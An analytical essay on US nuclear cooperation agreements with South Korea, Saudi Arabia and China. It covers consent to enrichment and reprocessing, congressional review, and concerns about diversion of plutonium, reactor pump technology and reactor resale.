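Both sides had so much to lose that neither could credibly threaten to let the agreement expire, and the two-year extension removed whatever pressure the deadline had created. The extension did little harm to either side. During those two years, the United States kept an agreement that fell short of U.S. law, while South Korea waited for easier re-exports and laboratory research and continued to ask permission case by case.

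The effect of the extra time is harder to establish. In September 2013 South Korea was still asking for advance consent to be written into the agreement, but by April 2015 it had accepted a procedure instead. The United States had approved oxide reduction ahead of the study's results and accepted an unprecedented commission. Countryman said that the negotiators used the time to go over every sentence and keep a technical agreement from becoming a political fight in either capital. This suggests that the extra time contributed more to the agreement than the deadline did. But the two governments might have been able to reach the same compromise in 2013 if they had been willing to explain it at home.

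Two years could not have resolved the central dispute, because the study meant to inform it was due to run until 2021. Nikitin and Holt noted in June 2015 that some people might ask whether the agreement delayed the controversy instead of resolving it. The agreement did delay it, on terms that suited Washington, because South Korea had to wait without the permission it wanted. A decade later, Nuclear Engineering International's *Korea presses US for expanded nuclear fuel rights* reported that the route to enrichment had led to no progress. By then Seoul was trying to reopen the agreement, which still had ten years left in its initial term.

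## South Korea's attempt to reopen the agreement before it expires

The 2015 negotiation gave South Korea a procedure for seeking American consent to enrichment and reprocessing. Both governments had relied on the Joint Fuel Cycle Study to provide the evidence on pyroprocessing, but the study ended in 2021 without reaching a conclusion. In October 2025, President Lee Jae Myung raised the matter with President Donald Trump during wider negotiations over tariffs, investment and submarines. He obtained a written statement of American support, ten years before the end of the agreement's initial term. A year later, talks on implementing the statement had stalled after one formal round.

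### A ten-year study without a verdict

Researchers from KAERI and two American laboratories, Idaho and Argonne, spent ten years on the study. They examined pyroprocessing and the sodium-cooled fast reactors that would burn the recovered plutonium. A steering committee of officials from both countries approved their report in 2021.

Some of the South Korean press treated the approval as a breakthrough. KED Global, a business news site, expected it to help the country use more than 17,500 tons of spent fuel. The science ministry in Seoul quickly corrected such accounts. Kim Bong-su's *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report* quotes the ministry's explanation that the joint report recorded the research and its results, reached no conclusion on whether pyroprocessing was feasible, and proposed more research. The ministry also denied that it was preparing to demonstrate the technology.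 South Korea spent about 670 billion won on this line of research between 1997 and 2017.

The government asked a domestic review committee to decide whether the work should continue, but did not publish the results, as Kim noted in *10 Years of Research and Reexamination?*. Without the data, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was inconclusive or the two governments disagreed about what it meant.

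Either way, the report was of little use for obtaining advance consent. The High-Level Bilateral Commission first had to be satisfied that a technique worked, and the study did not settle that. There was no joint study of enrichment.

Political trust also declined. *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the US Energy Department designated South Korea a "sensitive country", a term for states that pose a proliferation risk, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whom parliament was then impeaching for declaring martial law, had earlier suggested that South Korea might need nuclear weapons to deter the North.

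### The commitment of October 2025

Lee met Trump in the South Korean city of Gyeongju on October 29, 2025. The White House published the terms two weeks later in its *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025). South Korea would invest $350 billion in the United States, $150 billion of it in shipbuilding, and the United States would set its tariffs on South Korean cars and many other goods at 15 percent.

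The nuclear commitments are in two bullet points near the end. In the first, the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and peaceful reprocessing in South Korea. This support is "consistent with the bilateral 123 agreement and subject to U.S. legal requirements." In the second, the United States approves South Korea's construction of nuclear-powered attack submarines and promises to cooperate on the project, including on ways to obtain fuel.

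The first commitment goes further than anything American officials offered in 2015, when Countryman told senators that the United States had promised nothing. The phrase "will lead to" implies that approval is expected. But the commitment names no date, facility or quantity. Its two qualifications also keep the existing conditions, including the 20 percent ceiling on enrichment and the finding that the US secretary of energy must make.

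On November 14 Lee told reporters that Seoul had secured American support for enrichment and reprocessing, according to The Korea Daily's *The Korea-U.S. fact sheet and what it means*. His national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, was more careful, saying the same day that the two countries would still have to adjust the existing agreement through further consultations. Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025) quotes him as saying that the purpose was purely economic. According to Financial News, Lee disclosed in December that he and Trump had also discussed a joint enrichment project, with each country holding half, which the fact sheet does not mention.

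American officials have treated the same words as the start of a negotiation. In October 2026 one told reporters in Seoul that enrichment and reprocessing would need additional discussions on 123 agreements. The Arms Control Association (2026), in its analysis of the later Saudi agreement, describes Trump's position as a reversal of long-standing opposition to South Korean enrichment. It adds that the program under negotiation will not transfer any American technology. That would limit what an American partner could contribute to the joint project Lee described.

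### One round of talks

Formal negotiations began with talks in Seoul on June 2 and 3, 2026, seven months after the summit. First Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo led the South Korean delegation, and Under Secretary of State Allison Hooker led the American one. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park Ji-won, 2026) reported that both delegations included officials responsible for security, defense, energy and trade. Hooker called the first discussions a success that had "set the stage for continued technical conversations." In the same message, she said Washington was still pushing for progress on existing economic and security issues. The South Korean foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to speed up the talks.

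Newspim, a South Korean news agency, was less optimistic than the foreign ministry. On June 4 it warned of obstacles everywhere ahead. On July 13, while the ministry still hoped for meaningful progress within the year, Newspim reported that the negotiations on enrichment and reprocessing were in difficulty and moving far more slowly than expected.

By September Seoul was looking for allies outside the US government. According to Yonhap's *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance* (2026), Park Yoon-joo asked a delegation from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, for wider support in American academic and policy circles, and they discussed revising the 123 agreement. In late October *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park Ji-won, 2026) gave two common explanations for the slow pace: the complexity of enrichment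 and reprocessing, and a non-nuclear dispute over Coupang, a US-based e-commerce company.

The investment pledge was a bigger obstacle. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reported on November 8 that the security talks had effectively stalled since June. Lee's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in investment projects had held them up. Legally, none of the commitments in the fact sheet depends on any other, and the two governments set no order for carrying them out. The investment memorandum does not require South Korea to provide more than $20 billion a year, so the $200 billion outside shipbuilding could take ten years to pay. An American government that wants to see the money first could therefore find a reason to delay its own commitments for a long time, including its consent to enrichment.

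The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections on November 3, which added another complication. Ji reported concern that a divided US government would make both halves of the bargain harder to deliver. Chung Duck-koo, who heads a research foundation in Seoul, predicted two more years of particularly difficult diplomacy.

### Submarines and the ban on military use

The submarines have brought military questions into the nuclear talks. South Korea cannot buy American submarine fuel under the current 123 agreement, which rules out military use. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, said in June that such sales would need a separate agreement, probably a mutual defense agreement, and support in Congress. He thought this might take more than a year, as Lee Hyo-jin (2026) reported in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation,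 says ex-US official*.

The government's plan for the submarines does not require a South Korean enrichment plant. Seoul wants to build the submarines at home, run them on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent and buy the fuel from the United States. But in public debate, people keep treating the two projects as one. *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, Ellen Kim's (2026) analysis for the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, refers to a South Korean enrichment program that would support the submarines. If Seoul adopted that purpose, Wi's assurance that enrichment was purely economic would no longer be true.

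Nuclear submarines would also make inspection harder. Under a standard IAEA safeguards agreement, a country may take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose such as submarine propulsion. The country must first make an arrangement with the agency, but inspectors cannot check fuel inside a submarine at sea as they can in a power station. A country that both enriched uranium and ran nuclear submarines would therefore have more opportunity to hide the diversion of uranium to weapons than one that only enriched uranium.

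### Three legal routes

Officials in Seoul have said they are open to any legal form and want to settle the substance first. But the form matters because Congress would review only some of the options.

| Route | What it requires | What it could change | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval under the existing text | Endorsement by the commission, a written agreement and a finding by the US secretary of energy | Permission for enrichment below 20 percent or for reprocessing | No vote; for reprocessing, a report and a wait of at least 15 days |
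| Amendment | Agreement on changes to particular clauses | For example, the 20 percent ceiling or the commission's tests | Review for 90 days of continuous session |
| New agreement | Agreement on a complete text | Any provision, including the term | Review for 90 days of continuous session |

Approval under the existing agreement best fits the fact sheet's wording and avoids the long review. Ellen Kim argues that cooperation on submarines and fuel will ultimately require congressional approval. That is a fair description of the politics, and probably of the law on submarine fuel, but the administration could approve a civilian enrichment plant without a vote. Members of Congress who objected would have to pass a law to stop it.

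The drawback of this route for Seoul is that the United States would keep its veto. South Korea would get permission only for the facilities the two governments agreed on and would have to ask again for others. The secretary of energy would also have to defend a finding on proliferation risk, and the joint study contains no conclusion on reprocessing that the secretary could cite.

An amendment or a new agreement could give South Korea a more permanent right, but it would have to go to Congress. Trump could veto a resolution of disapproval, and even after the midterms the Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Their control of the committees gives them more practical influence, because they can hold hearings, demand documents and delay other business that the administration wants.

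### What Saudi Arabia obtained

On July 22, 2026, while the Korean talks were stalled, the United States and Saudi Arabia announced a 123 agreement after more than a decade of negotiations. According to the Arms Control Association, earlier attempts had failed over American demands that Saudi Arabia give up enrichment and reprocessing and accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and helps them look for undeclared activities. The Trump administration dropped both demands and settled for extra inspections at sites where the two countries cooperate.

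The text does not authorize enrichment outright. It sets out a sequence:

1. A two-year joint study begins when the agreement takes effect. It covers enrichment and conversion, the step that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.
2. If the two governments then agree in writing, enrichment may go ahead. A plant using American technology would be limited to 5 percent.
3. A second study could open the way to enrichment of up to 20 percent.

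Dalton (2026) noted in *US Signs Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* that Trump denied the agreement allowed enrichment. That is true only because the two governments have yet to take the second step. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and operate so that Saudi staff had no direct access to the centrifuges. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

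*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of a further provision that would free Saudi Arabia to pursue enrichment after ten years, alone or with another foreign partner, if the study does not support it. The published text contains no such clause, but the administration also sent Congress two classified side letters.

A day after the announcement, Trump wrote that approval was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the framework under which several Arab states have recognized Israel since 2020. Lee, Kim and Madhani's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) reports that this surprised the Saudis. The agreement does not mention the accords, and the administration sent it to Congress on August 24 without adding the condition, though officials continued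 to insist that Saudi Arabia join. On December 3, the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) still expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, although the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

Since 2015, South Korea has had a similar path to enrichment, which requires a study and then a written agreement and has a ceiling of 20 percent. The Saudi terms are mostly more favorable, although their first ceiling is lower. The Saudi study has a two-year limit, while the South Korean commission has no deadline, and the use of American technology is at least under discussion for Saudi Arabia. The most valuable difference would be the reported ten-year provision, because an American refusal would lose much of its effect after a decade, whereas South Korea has no permission until the United States agrees.

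In 2015 Washington worried that other countries would demand whatever terms South Korea received. By 2026 South Korea was comparing its own terms with Saudi Arabia's. Ellen Kim calls the Saudi agreement a test case because its reception in Congress will indicate how much opposition a Korean arrangement would meet.

### Equal treatment and the case against it

The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), an editorial published four days after the Saudi announcement, compares South Korea's record with Saudi Arabia's. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, 13 years before Saudi Arabia, and ratified the Additional Protocol in 2004. It operates 26 commercial reactors, and Saudi Arabia has yet to build one. Lee has called demands for a South Korean nuclear arsenal irresponsible, while the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country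 would build a bomb if Iran did.

The editorial overstates South Korea's record when it says that Seoul has consistently complied with safeguards, since South Korea admitted in 2004 to undeclared nuclear experiments. The comparison with Saudi Arabia still favors South Korea. If the United States will consider enrichment in Saudi Arabia, it cannot easily tell Seoul that it opposes the spread of enrichment technology on principle.

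But the United States could also remove the inconsistency by refusing both countries. Critics of the Saudi agreement object to it partly because other governments will cite it. The United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, can ask to revisit its agreement if another state in the region gets better terms. South Koreans strengthen this objection when they cite the Saudi text. Seoul's best reply is that refusing only South Korea, which has the better record, would not restore the old rule. That reply will be much stronger if the Saudi study leads to a plant than if the agreement fails over Israel.

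The commercial argument for South Korean enrichment is better than it was in 2015, when the world had ample enrichment capacity. US law will prevent imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028, and the editorial argues that plants in allied countries would make supply more secure. But the American official who spoke in Seoul in October said that the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity, partly so that reactors sold abroad would have reliable fuel. Under that plan, South Korea would buy enrichment from the United States, and a South Korean plant would take business from American ones.

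The nonproliferation concern is that a later South Korean government might use an enrichment plant to make material for nuclear weapons. Davenport points to an active debate in South Korea about acquiring such weapons, and Kang warned that public support for them was complicating the negotiations. Lee's assurances cannot bind his successors, and the agreement may run until 2040. If a future government did decide to build weapons, the United States could demand its material back, but the demand would be hard to enforce and might come too late.

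Ellen Kim argues that Seoul should offer stricter inspections than its present obligations require. These would increase the chance of detecting a diversion early, but inspectors cannot stop a government that has decided to expel them. Joint ownership might add more protection, because if American staff worked at the plant, a government that wanted to misuse it would have to take it from an ally. This may be the best argument for the 50-50 project, but the protection would depend on who operated the plant and controlled its technology, and neither government has published a plan.

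The two Koreas also renounced enrichment and reprocessing facilities in a 1992 declaration. Arms Control Association's *South Korean Reprocessing*, written before the 2015 agreement, argued that pyroprocessing in the South would be inconsistent with that declaration. Seoul can reply that North Korea broke it long ago and that the South's continued compliance does little to restrain the North. Setting the declaration aside would still do diplomatic damage, since Lee and Trump reaffirmed in the fact sheet that they want the North to give up its nuclear weapons. When they announced their plans for the South, North Korean state media accused Washington of helping it become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state."

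Without settling this dispute or changing the 2015 agreement, South Korea could ask for much of what Saudi Arabia received. The commission could begin a two-year study of enrichment and set a date for a decision. The study would not need approval from Congress, and it would commit the United States to giving an answer, though not necessarily its consent, before the consultations due in 2032.

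## China's 2015 renewal and the dispute over diversion

South Korea has spent more than a decade asking for American consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. China obtained advance consent to both in 2015, although the consent to reprocess needs a further step before it takes effect. China already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so American negotiators saw little point in withholding consent. The argument in Washington was about whether China would divert what it bought for its power stations. Members of Congress feared that China would use it in warheads or submarines, or sell it to other countries.

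### The agreement that stood idle until 1998

Negotiations on the first agreement began in 1981 and ran into trouble over American consent rights, which Chinese officials regarded as an infringement of sovereignty. According to the Congressional Research Service's August 2015 report *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, American officials wanted an agreement ready for President Reagan's first visit to China. The two sides initialed one on April 30, 1984, at the end of his trip, and signed it in July 1985.

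The United States and China got past the dispute by using vague wording. In Article 5(2) of the *Agreement Between the United States and China for Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses*, each side declares that it has no plans to reprocess material covered by the agreement or to enrich it to 20 percent or more. If either side later wanted to do so, the two would consult, consider the request "favorably" and seek an agreement within six months. If they could not agree, they would consult again about interim measures. The Reagan administration told Congress that China could not go ahead over an American objection. But the article does not mention consent, and Thomas Roberts, the acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote to Reagan that he would have preferred a clear statement of American rights.

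China also refused IAEA safeguards on what it bought from the United States. The two governments instead agreed to visits and exchanges of information, left the details for later, and recorded that bilateral safeguards "are not required" between nuclear-weapon states.

Congress worried about China's conduct as well as the text of the agreement. China had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and there were reports of Chinese technicians at a secret enrichment plant in Pakistan. Chinese leaders promised not to help other countries build nuclear weapons, but gave some details only orally. Markey, then a member of the House, complained that an American ambassador had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy, and that Chinese officials had reportedly nodded but declined to sign it.

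In December 1985 Congress approved the agreement on condition that the president certify three things before any export:

- the visits and exchanges of information would be effective in ensuring peaceful use;
- China had given further details of its nonproliferation policy, and nothing in them triggered the American ban on nuclear exports to countries that help others get the bomb;
- the promise to consider China's requests favorably did not oblige the United States to approve them.

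Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. Bill Clinton later said the United States had held back because of continuing questions about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's weapons program. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress passed a law that suspended nuclear cooperation and required a further certification that China was not helping any other country acquire nuclear explosives.

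The deadlock ended when both governments wanted a successful summit. China asked the United States to put the agreement into effect, American companies lobbied for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion, and the Clinton administration considered making the certification the centerpiece of President Jiang Zemin's visit in October 1997. Shortly before the visit, China joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter to begin no new nuclear projects in Iran. Clinton certified in January 1998, and Congress let the review period run out on March 18. The Energy Department still held up 16 applications to export technology because the two governments disagreed about assurances against resale, a dispute they settled in 2003.

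Countryman gave the 1985 conditions much of the credit for China's better behavior. In May 2015, at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2018), he said that they had led China to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, stop some forms of cooperation with Pakistan and publish its first lists of controlled exports. He also credited them with China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export rules. But China joined in 2004, six years after trade had opened, so the conditions are unlikely to explain that step. China had other reasons to change course in the 1990s, but the timing of its promise on Iran suggests that it was willing to make some concessions for access to American reactors.

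### What was at stake in 2015

The 1985 agreement was due to expire on December 30, 2015. By then China was the largest export market for the American nuclear industry. It had 26 power reactors in operation and 23 under construction, and planned to spend about $11.2 billion a year on new ones over the following decade. In 2007 Westinghouse, an American company that by 2015 belonged mostly to Toshiba of Japan, sold China four reactors for $8 billion. They were a new type, the AP1000, which relies on gravity and evaporation to cool the core in an accident. All four were still under construction in 2015.

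Baker Donelson, a law firm that represented the nuclear industry, estimated that this work supported about 8,000 jobs directly and another 20,000 indirectly, in 20 American states. It expected up to 20 more AP1000s to support only 7,000 to 8,000 jobs in total. That is little more than a quarter as many jobs from up to five times as many reactors, because Westinghouse had agreed to transfer its technology and Chinese companies would do more of the work. Westinghouse valued the next six reactors at $25 billion, of which American exports might make up only $2.5 billion. Both firms wanted the agreement renewed, but even their estimates showed that the business would shrink.

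A lapse would have halted trade in hardware, which inspectors can count, but not necessarily transfers of know-how, which worried critics at least as much. Frank Klotz, then head of the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, confirmed in written answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Part 810 approvals for such transfers could continue.

Countryman also warned that American companies with joint ventures in China would have to leave behind the hardware and technology they had provided, because the old agreement gave the United States no right to their return. He expected that China would break off talks on export controls and that Russian and French suppliers would take over the market.

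The two governments negotiated for about two and a half years and signed a new agreement in Beijing on April 13, 2015. They could have extended the old one by mutual consent, but it dated from before China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an extension would have kept the wording that Congress had disliked from the start.

### The old text and the new

| Subject | 1985 agreement | 2015 agreement |
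|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | No plans on either side; if that changes, consult and seek agreement within six months | Advance consent, effective once both sides agree on procedures |
| Enrichment | The same wording, for enrichment to 20 percent or more | Permitted below 20 percent |
| Military use | Forbidden for material, facilities and components | Forbidden for technology and information too |
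| Inspection | Visits and exchanges of information | China's IAEA safeguards, with bilateral inspection as a fallback |
| Inventories | Exchange of information on national accounting systems | Annual report, if either side asks |
| Technology transfers | Permitted, with no special procedure | Approved technologies and recipients on lists that both sides review yearly |
| Breach | Right to cease cooperation | Right to suspend or cease cooperation |
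| Exit without a breach | No clause | One year's notice |

The largest change concerned reprocessing. Article 6 of the 2015 agreement, as published by the U.S. Department of State, begins by banning reprocessing unless both sides consent. The next paragraph gives that consent, but it takes effect only after the two sides settle arrangements for guarding the material, storing it and protecting the environment. China may then use the separated plutonium only at facilities that both governments have approved in writing. This is clearer than the old clause and gives the United States a final opportunity to delay, although an American government that refused to discuss procedures would have to explain why it had granted consent.

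The work must take place at facilities where IAEA safeguards apply or, if no suitable one exists, at a facility that is eligible for them. As a nuclear-weapon state, China gives the IAEA a list of the facilities it is willing to open to inspectors, which makes them eligible. The agency may select some of them for safeguards but does not have to, so inspectors may never have visited an eligible plant. Countryman expected reprocessing to take place at a plant that China was negotiating to buy from the French company Areva, under the same inspections as in a country without nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not require this.

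When Corker asked why China should receive advance consent, Countryman replied that China already had many enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a refusal would have no practical effect. Two experts pointed to a weakness in this answer at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, *Reviewing the U.S. China Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015). Henry Sokolski, director of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, and Sharon Squassoni, who worked on proliferation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both said that Russia also has nuclear weapons and reprocessing plants but has no advance consent in its agreement. Sokolski said that Russia has to ask for consent each time.

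Corker also presented the permission to enrich as new, which was only partly right because the 1985 clause mentioned enrichment only at 20 percent or more. The new text removed any doubt about lower levels, which power reactors need.

The new inspection rights would apply only if China stopped carrying out its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The two governments would then look for a substitute, and in the meantime American officials could review the design of plants, demand records, and send inspectors and measuring devices. But the inspectors could enter only if China let them in, and China would have just stopped cooperating with the IAEA. The rights are probably useful because a refusal would put China in open breach and allow the United States to end cooperation.

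The annual inventories and the lists were meant to give American officials a better view of what China held. Besides the general report on request, each side must give the other a yearly inventory of technology it has passed on to third countries. The two sides also exchange information each year on tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of a nuclear weapon.

The lists changed how the United States obtains China's nonproliferation assurances for technology transfers. Previously, the State Department had to seek them for each application, which slowed approvals. Now the two governments draw up one list of technologies and another of recipients. The technology list can cover reactors, uranium conversion and ordinary fuel fabrication, but not enrichment or reprocessing. When the United States authorizes a transfer of a listed technology to a listed recipient, it notifies China,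 and China confirms in writing that it is aware of the transfer.

Matt Salmon, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, thought this was the wrong moment to make approvals easier. Klotz answered that American agencies would vet each application as thoroughly as before, and that China's assurances would carry more weight because they were now part of a binding agreement. Sokolski replied that if the vetting had not changed, Congress could safely write that into law. This was a fair test of the administration's position, since such a law would have put no new burden on exporters if Klotz was right.

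The new terms also applied to everything already delivered, which may have been the best part of the deal for the United States. The 1985 agreement had a clause that kept some obligations in force after it ended. If it had expired without a replacement, its vague wording on reprocessing and weak inspection provisions would have governed the four Westinghouse reactors for as long as they existed. The 2015 text instead brought the reactors under IAEA safeguards and the new military ban.

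### Plutonium for weapons

The oldest of the three diversion worries was that China might take plutonium from the spent fuel of American-type reactors and use it in warheads. Sokolski's center asked whether it was sound policy to allow reprocessing when inspectors might not be able to give timely warning of a massive diversion. It argued that China might want to build up its arsenal faster at some point during the agreement's 30-year term.

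The Congressional Research Service considered this scenario improbable. It accepted that plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be used in weapons, and that operators could improve its quality by refueling more often. But it gave several reasons why China was unlikely to do so:

- The Defense Department expected China to maintain a "limited, but survivable" nuclear force and not to increase it significantly in the near future.
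- China already had about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium for military use.
- It mined and imported uranium, so it was unclear why it would need another source of material.
- No country had ever made its weapons plutonium in reactors of this type.

Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the report, added that China had produced its weapons material in dedicated military reactors and plants. He thought it extremely unlikely that China would break an agreement with the United States to get more of it from civilian facilities. Australia, which had sold uranium to China under a similar agreement since 2007, reported that all of its material was accounted for.

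These replies are convincing for the years immediately after 2015, but less so for the whole term of the agreement. Nongovernmental analysts put China's arsenal at about 250 warheads, and the Defense Department counted 50 to 60 intercontinental missiles. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, 1.8 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 225 weapons, or 450 at 4 kilograms, a common estimate for modern designs. A government that wanted a thousand warheads would need more. The forecast of a limited force has not held up, since China's arsenal has more than doubled.

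If each of the four AP1000 power reactors discharged 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, together they would produce about 800 kilograms of plutonium annually. At that rate, they would match China's entire military stock of plutonium in a little over two years. The plutonium would remain in the spent fuel until China could reprocess it, but the country was planning commercial plants to do so.

Hibbs's argument still has force, because China could build new military reactors without breaking any promise to the United States. Refusing consent to reprocessing would also have protected very little, because the US right of consent covers only US-obligated material. China operated 26 reactors in 2015, and the Westinghouse reactors were not yet running. The reprocessing clause also would not cover a later reactor that China built from Westinghouse's drawings with its own equipment and non-American fuel.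 If China decided to use civilian plutonium for weapons, it would have plenty that the United States had no say over.

Sokolski took some account of this in his proposal. He wanted the president to certify that the United States would authorize each Chinese reprocessing campaign separately, as it did for Russia. He mainly hoped to discourage large-scale reprocessing in East Asia, where he feared that China, Japan and South Korea would each cite the others' plans. Case-by-case consent might have helped a little by sending a signal to Tokyo and Seoul, but it would not have kept plutonium from the Chinese military.

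### Reactor pumps in submarines

Each AP1000 circulates its cooling water with canned pumps, in which the motor and pump share one sealed housing, so no rotating shaft passes through a seal that could leak radioactive water. These pumps are also quiet, which helps a submarine avoid detection. Senator Robert Menendez told the hearing that the manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, also made the coolant pumps for American nuclear submarines, and that the AP1000's pumps were a scaled-up version. He asked whether China could copy them for its navy.

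Countryman would answer only in a classified session. The public part of the government's proliferation assessment, which went to Congress with the agreement, was general, but it found that China's plan for strengthening its military combined foreign technology with closer integration of civilian and military industry. This required "close scrutiny of all end users" of American technology. Countryman had no doubt that China would try to benefit militarily from what it bought, and said his job was to stop it through licensing.

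Some observers thought the attempt had already succeeded. Sokolski told the House that officials now believed China had probably diverted the pump technology but were reluctant to say so because of the legal consequences. Salmon spoke of China's "likely violation" of its pledge. Corker said the witnesses had clearly stated that China was violating the existing agreement, although they had not said so in public. Countryman had told Markey only that such a diversion would be a violation if it occurred. The public record therefore shows strong suspicion among people with access to classified briefings, but no confirmation.

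It is also unclear whether copying the pumps would have violated the 1985 agreement, as Countryman implied. The agreement bans military use of material, facilities and components, and its definition of a facility includes coolant pumps, so installing a delivered pump in a submarine would plainly have been a breach. Building a new pump from copied drawings might not have been, because the ban does not mention technology. China had, however, separately promised to use transferred technology only for peaceful purposes. The ban in the 2015 agreement does cover technology.

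Closing it did not make violations easier to detect. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material and do not search shipyards for pumps. American officials would have to learn of a copied design through intelligence, and might then be unwilling to reveal how they knew. China could also obtain designs in ways that no agreement could control. Markey reminded the committee that the Justice Department had indicted five members of the Chinese military in 2014 for hacking American companies, and that the stolen information included material on the AP1000.

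This worry had the most evidence of the three. It was still a poor reason to let the agreement lapse, because expiry would have stopped further pump sales without recovering the pumps already in China or erasing what Chinese engineers had learned from them. The worry was a better reason to examine each new transfer closely. Squassoni suggested that Congress require reports on what China was doing to separate its civilian nuclear sites and staff from its military ones. Daniel Lipman, who represented the industry at the Nuclear Energy Institute, said this sounded reasonable.

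### Resale to third countries

China wanted to export its own reactors. Under its contract with Westinghouse, it could use the AP1000 design at home but could sell modified versions abroad only together with Westinghouse. The exception was a substantially larger reactor based on the same technology, which China could sell anywhere except the United States and Japan, subject to American export controls. In 2015 China was preparing to build the first such reactor, the CAP1400.

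The 2015 agreement bars each side from passing on the other's technology without consent. Klotz told the House that the United States had told China that this rule covered American technology in the CAP1400. Representative Gerald Connolly asked what would happen if China modified the design significantly, and Klotz said that officials would have to judge case by case how much of it was still American. Connolly replied that a Chinese lawyer could drive "a big PLA truck" (People's Liberation Army) through that hole. Klotz also could not say that China had accepted the American interpretation, because China had not yet exported a CAP1400.

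The agreement's text supports Connolly's concern. The resale clause covers equipment and technology that came from the United States, but does not mention equipment that China builds with that technology. A separate provision applies the rules on physical protection, military use and safeguards to such equipment, but not the rule on resale. The American claim to a say over CAP1400 exports therefore depends on the American technology in the reactor, and weakens as Chinese engineers replace that technology with their own. Sokolski asked Congress to require the government to publish a definition of an American-designed reactor. He thought officials were leaving the question to Westinghouse, which had an interest in the answer because its contracts included the sale of technology.

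Lipman offered South Korea as a reassuring precedent. Its companies had been improving an American design since the 1980s, and American export controls still applied to the result. The comparison helps with the legal point, but South Korea is an ally that depends on the United States for its defense, so it had stronger reasons than China to accept the American view of where its technology came from.

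China's record in Pakistan was not encouraging either. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, the other members let it finish the reactors it had already begun there, although Pakistan did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China later agreed to build more, which the proliferation assessment called inconsistent with China's commitments. Countryman distinguished stretching the group's rules from breaking a binding agreement with the United States. The Pakistan case did not involve American technology, so it shows only that China interprets its export commitments loosely when it wants a sale.

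### Hearings without a vote

President Obama sent the agreement to Congress on April 21, 2015. At the Senate hearing three weeks later, much of the questioning was about matters outside the text, such as the Chinese companies and brokers still selling equipment for missile and weapons programs to Iran and North Korea. The best known was Li Fangwei, also called Karl Lee, whom Countryman described as a primary procurement agent for Iran's missile program. The United States had indicted him and offered a $5 million reward, but he remained active in China. Countryman blamed China's limited capacity and limited will. Markey thought a government that could jail journalists and shut down websites overnight could also stop one businessman.

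Menendez and Cardin asked why the administration had not used the negotiations to press China on these sales. Countryman said he raised the sales constantly, but in other talks. He argued that the agreement benefited both countries and could have provided additional leverage only if it had been a "giveaway program." In July he told the House that it was "not a lever." Klotz's testimony fits poorly with this. He said American experts had gained unprecedented access to Chinese nuclear sites because China valued the agreement, and if China valued it that much, the United States had something to bargain with.

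The American position was still weaker than it had been in 1997. At that time, China wanted access to a trade that had not begun, and no American reactor project would suffer if the United States waited. In 2015 Westinghouse had four unfinished reactors in China, and a delay would have hurt American companies within months. When Menendez asked whether the United States wanted the agreement more than China did, Countryman answered that he did not know.

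Menendez also suggested a condition similar to those of 1985. Before licensing any reactors beyond the first four, the president would have to certify that China was fully cooperating to stop missile exports to Iran and North Korea. Countryman said he could certify that the trend was improving but not that it was completely satisfactory, and that few countries could meet an absolute standard. Corker closed the hearing by saying the Senate might want to attach a series of conditions.

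Senator Marco Rubio asked in a written question whether the administration had considered a term shorter than 30 years. The administration replied that a long term gave American suppliers and their investors more certainty, and that the United States could leave the agreement at any time with a year's notice. These reasons are in tension, since an investor who relied on the 30-year term would also have to consider the notice clause.

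In May, Representatives Joe Wilson, a Republican, and Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, introduced a resolution to approve the agreement. On July 15 Rubio and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a resolution of disfavor, which went onto the Senate's calendar automatically, without a committee vote. The House held its hearing the next day, with only 15 days of the review period left. By then even Sokolski thought it would be a mistake to block the agreement, and he said nobody was going to do so. He asked for conditions that would neither delay the agreement nor need China's approval. Squassoni proposed that the president certify every five years that China was improving its export controls.

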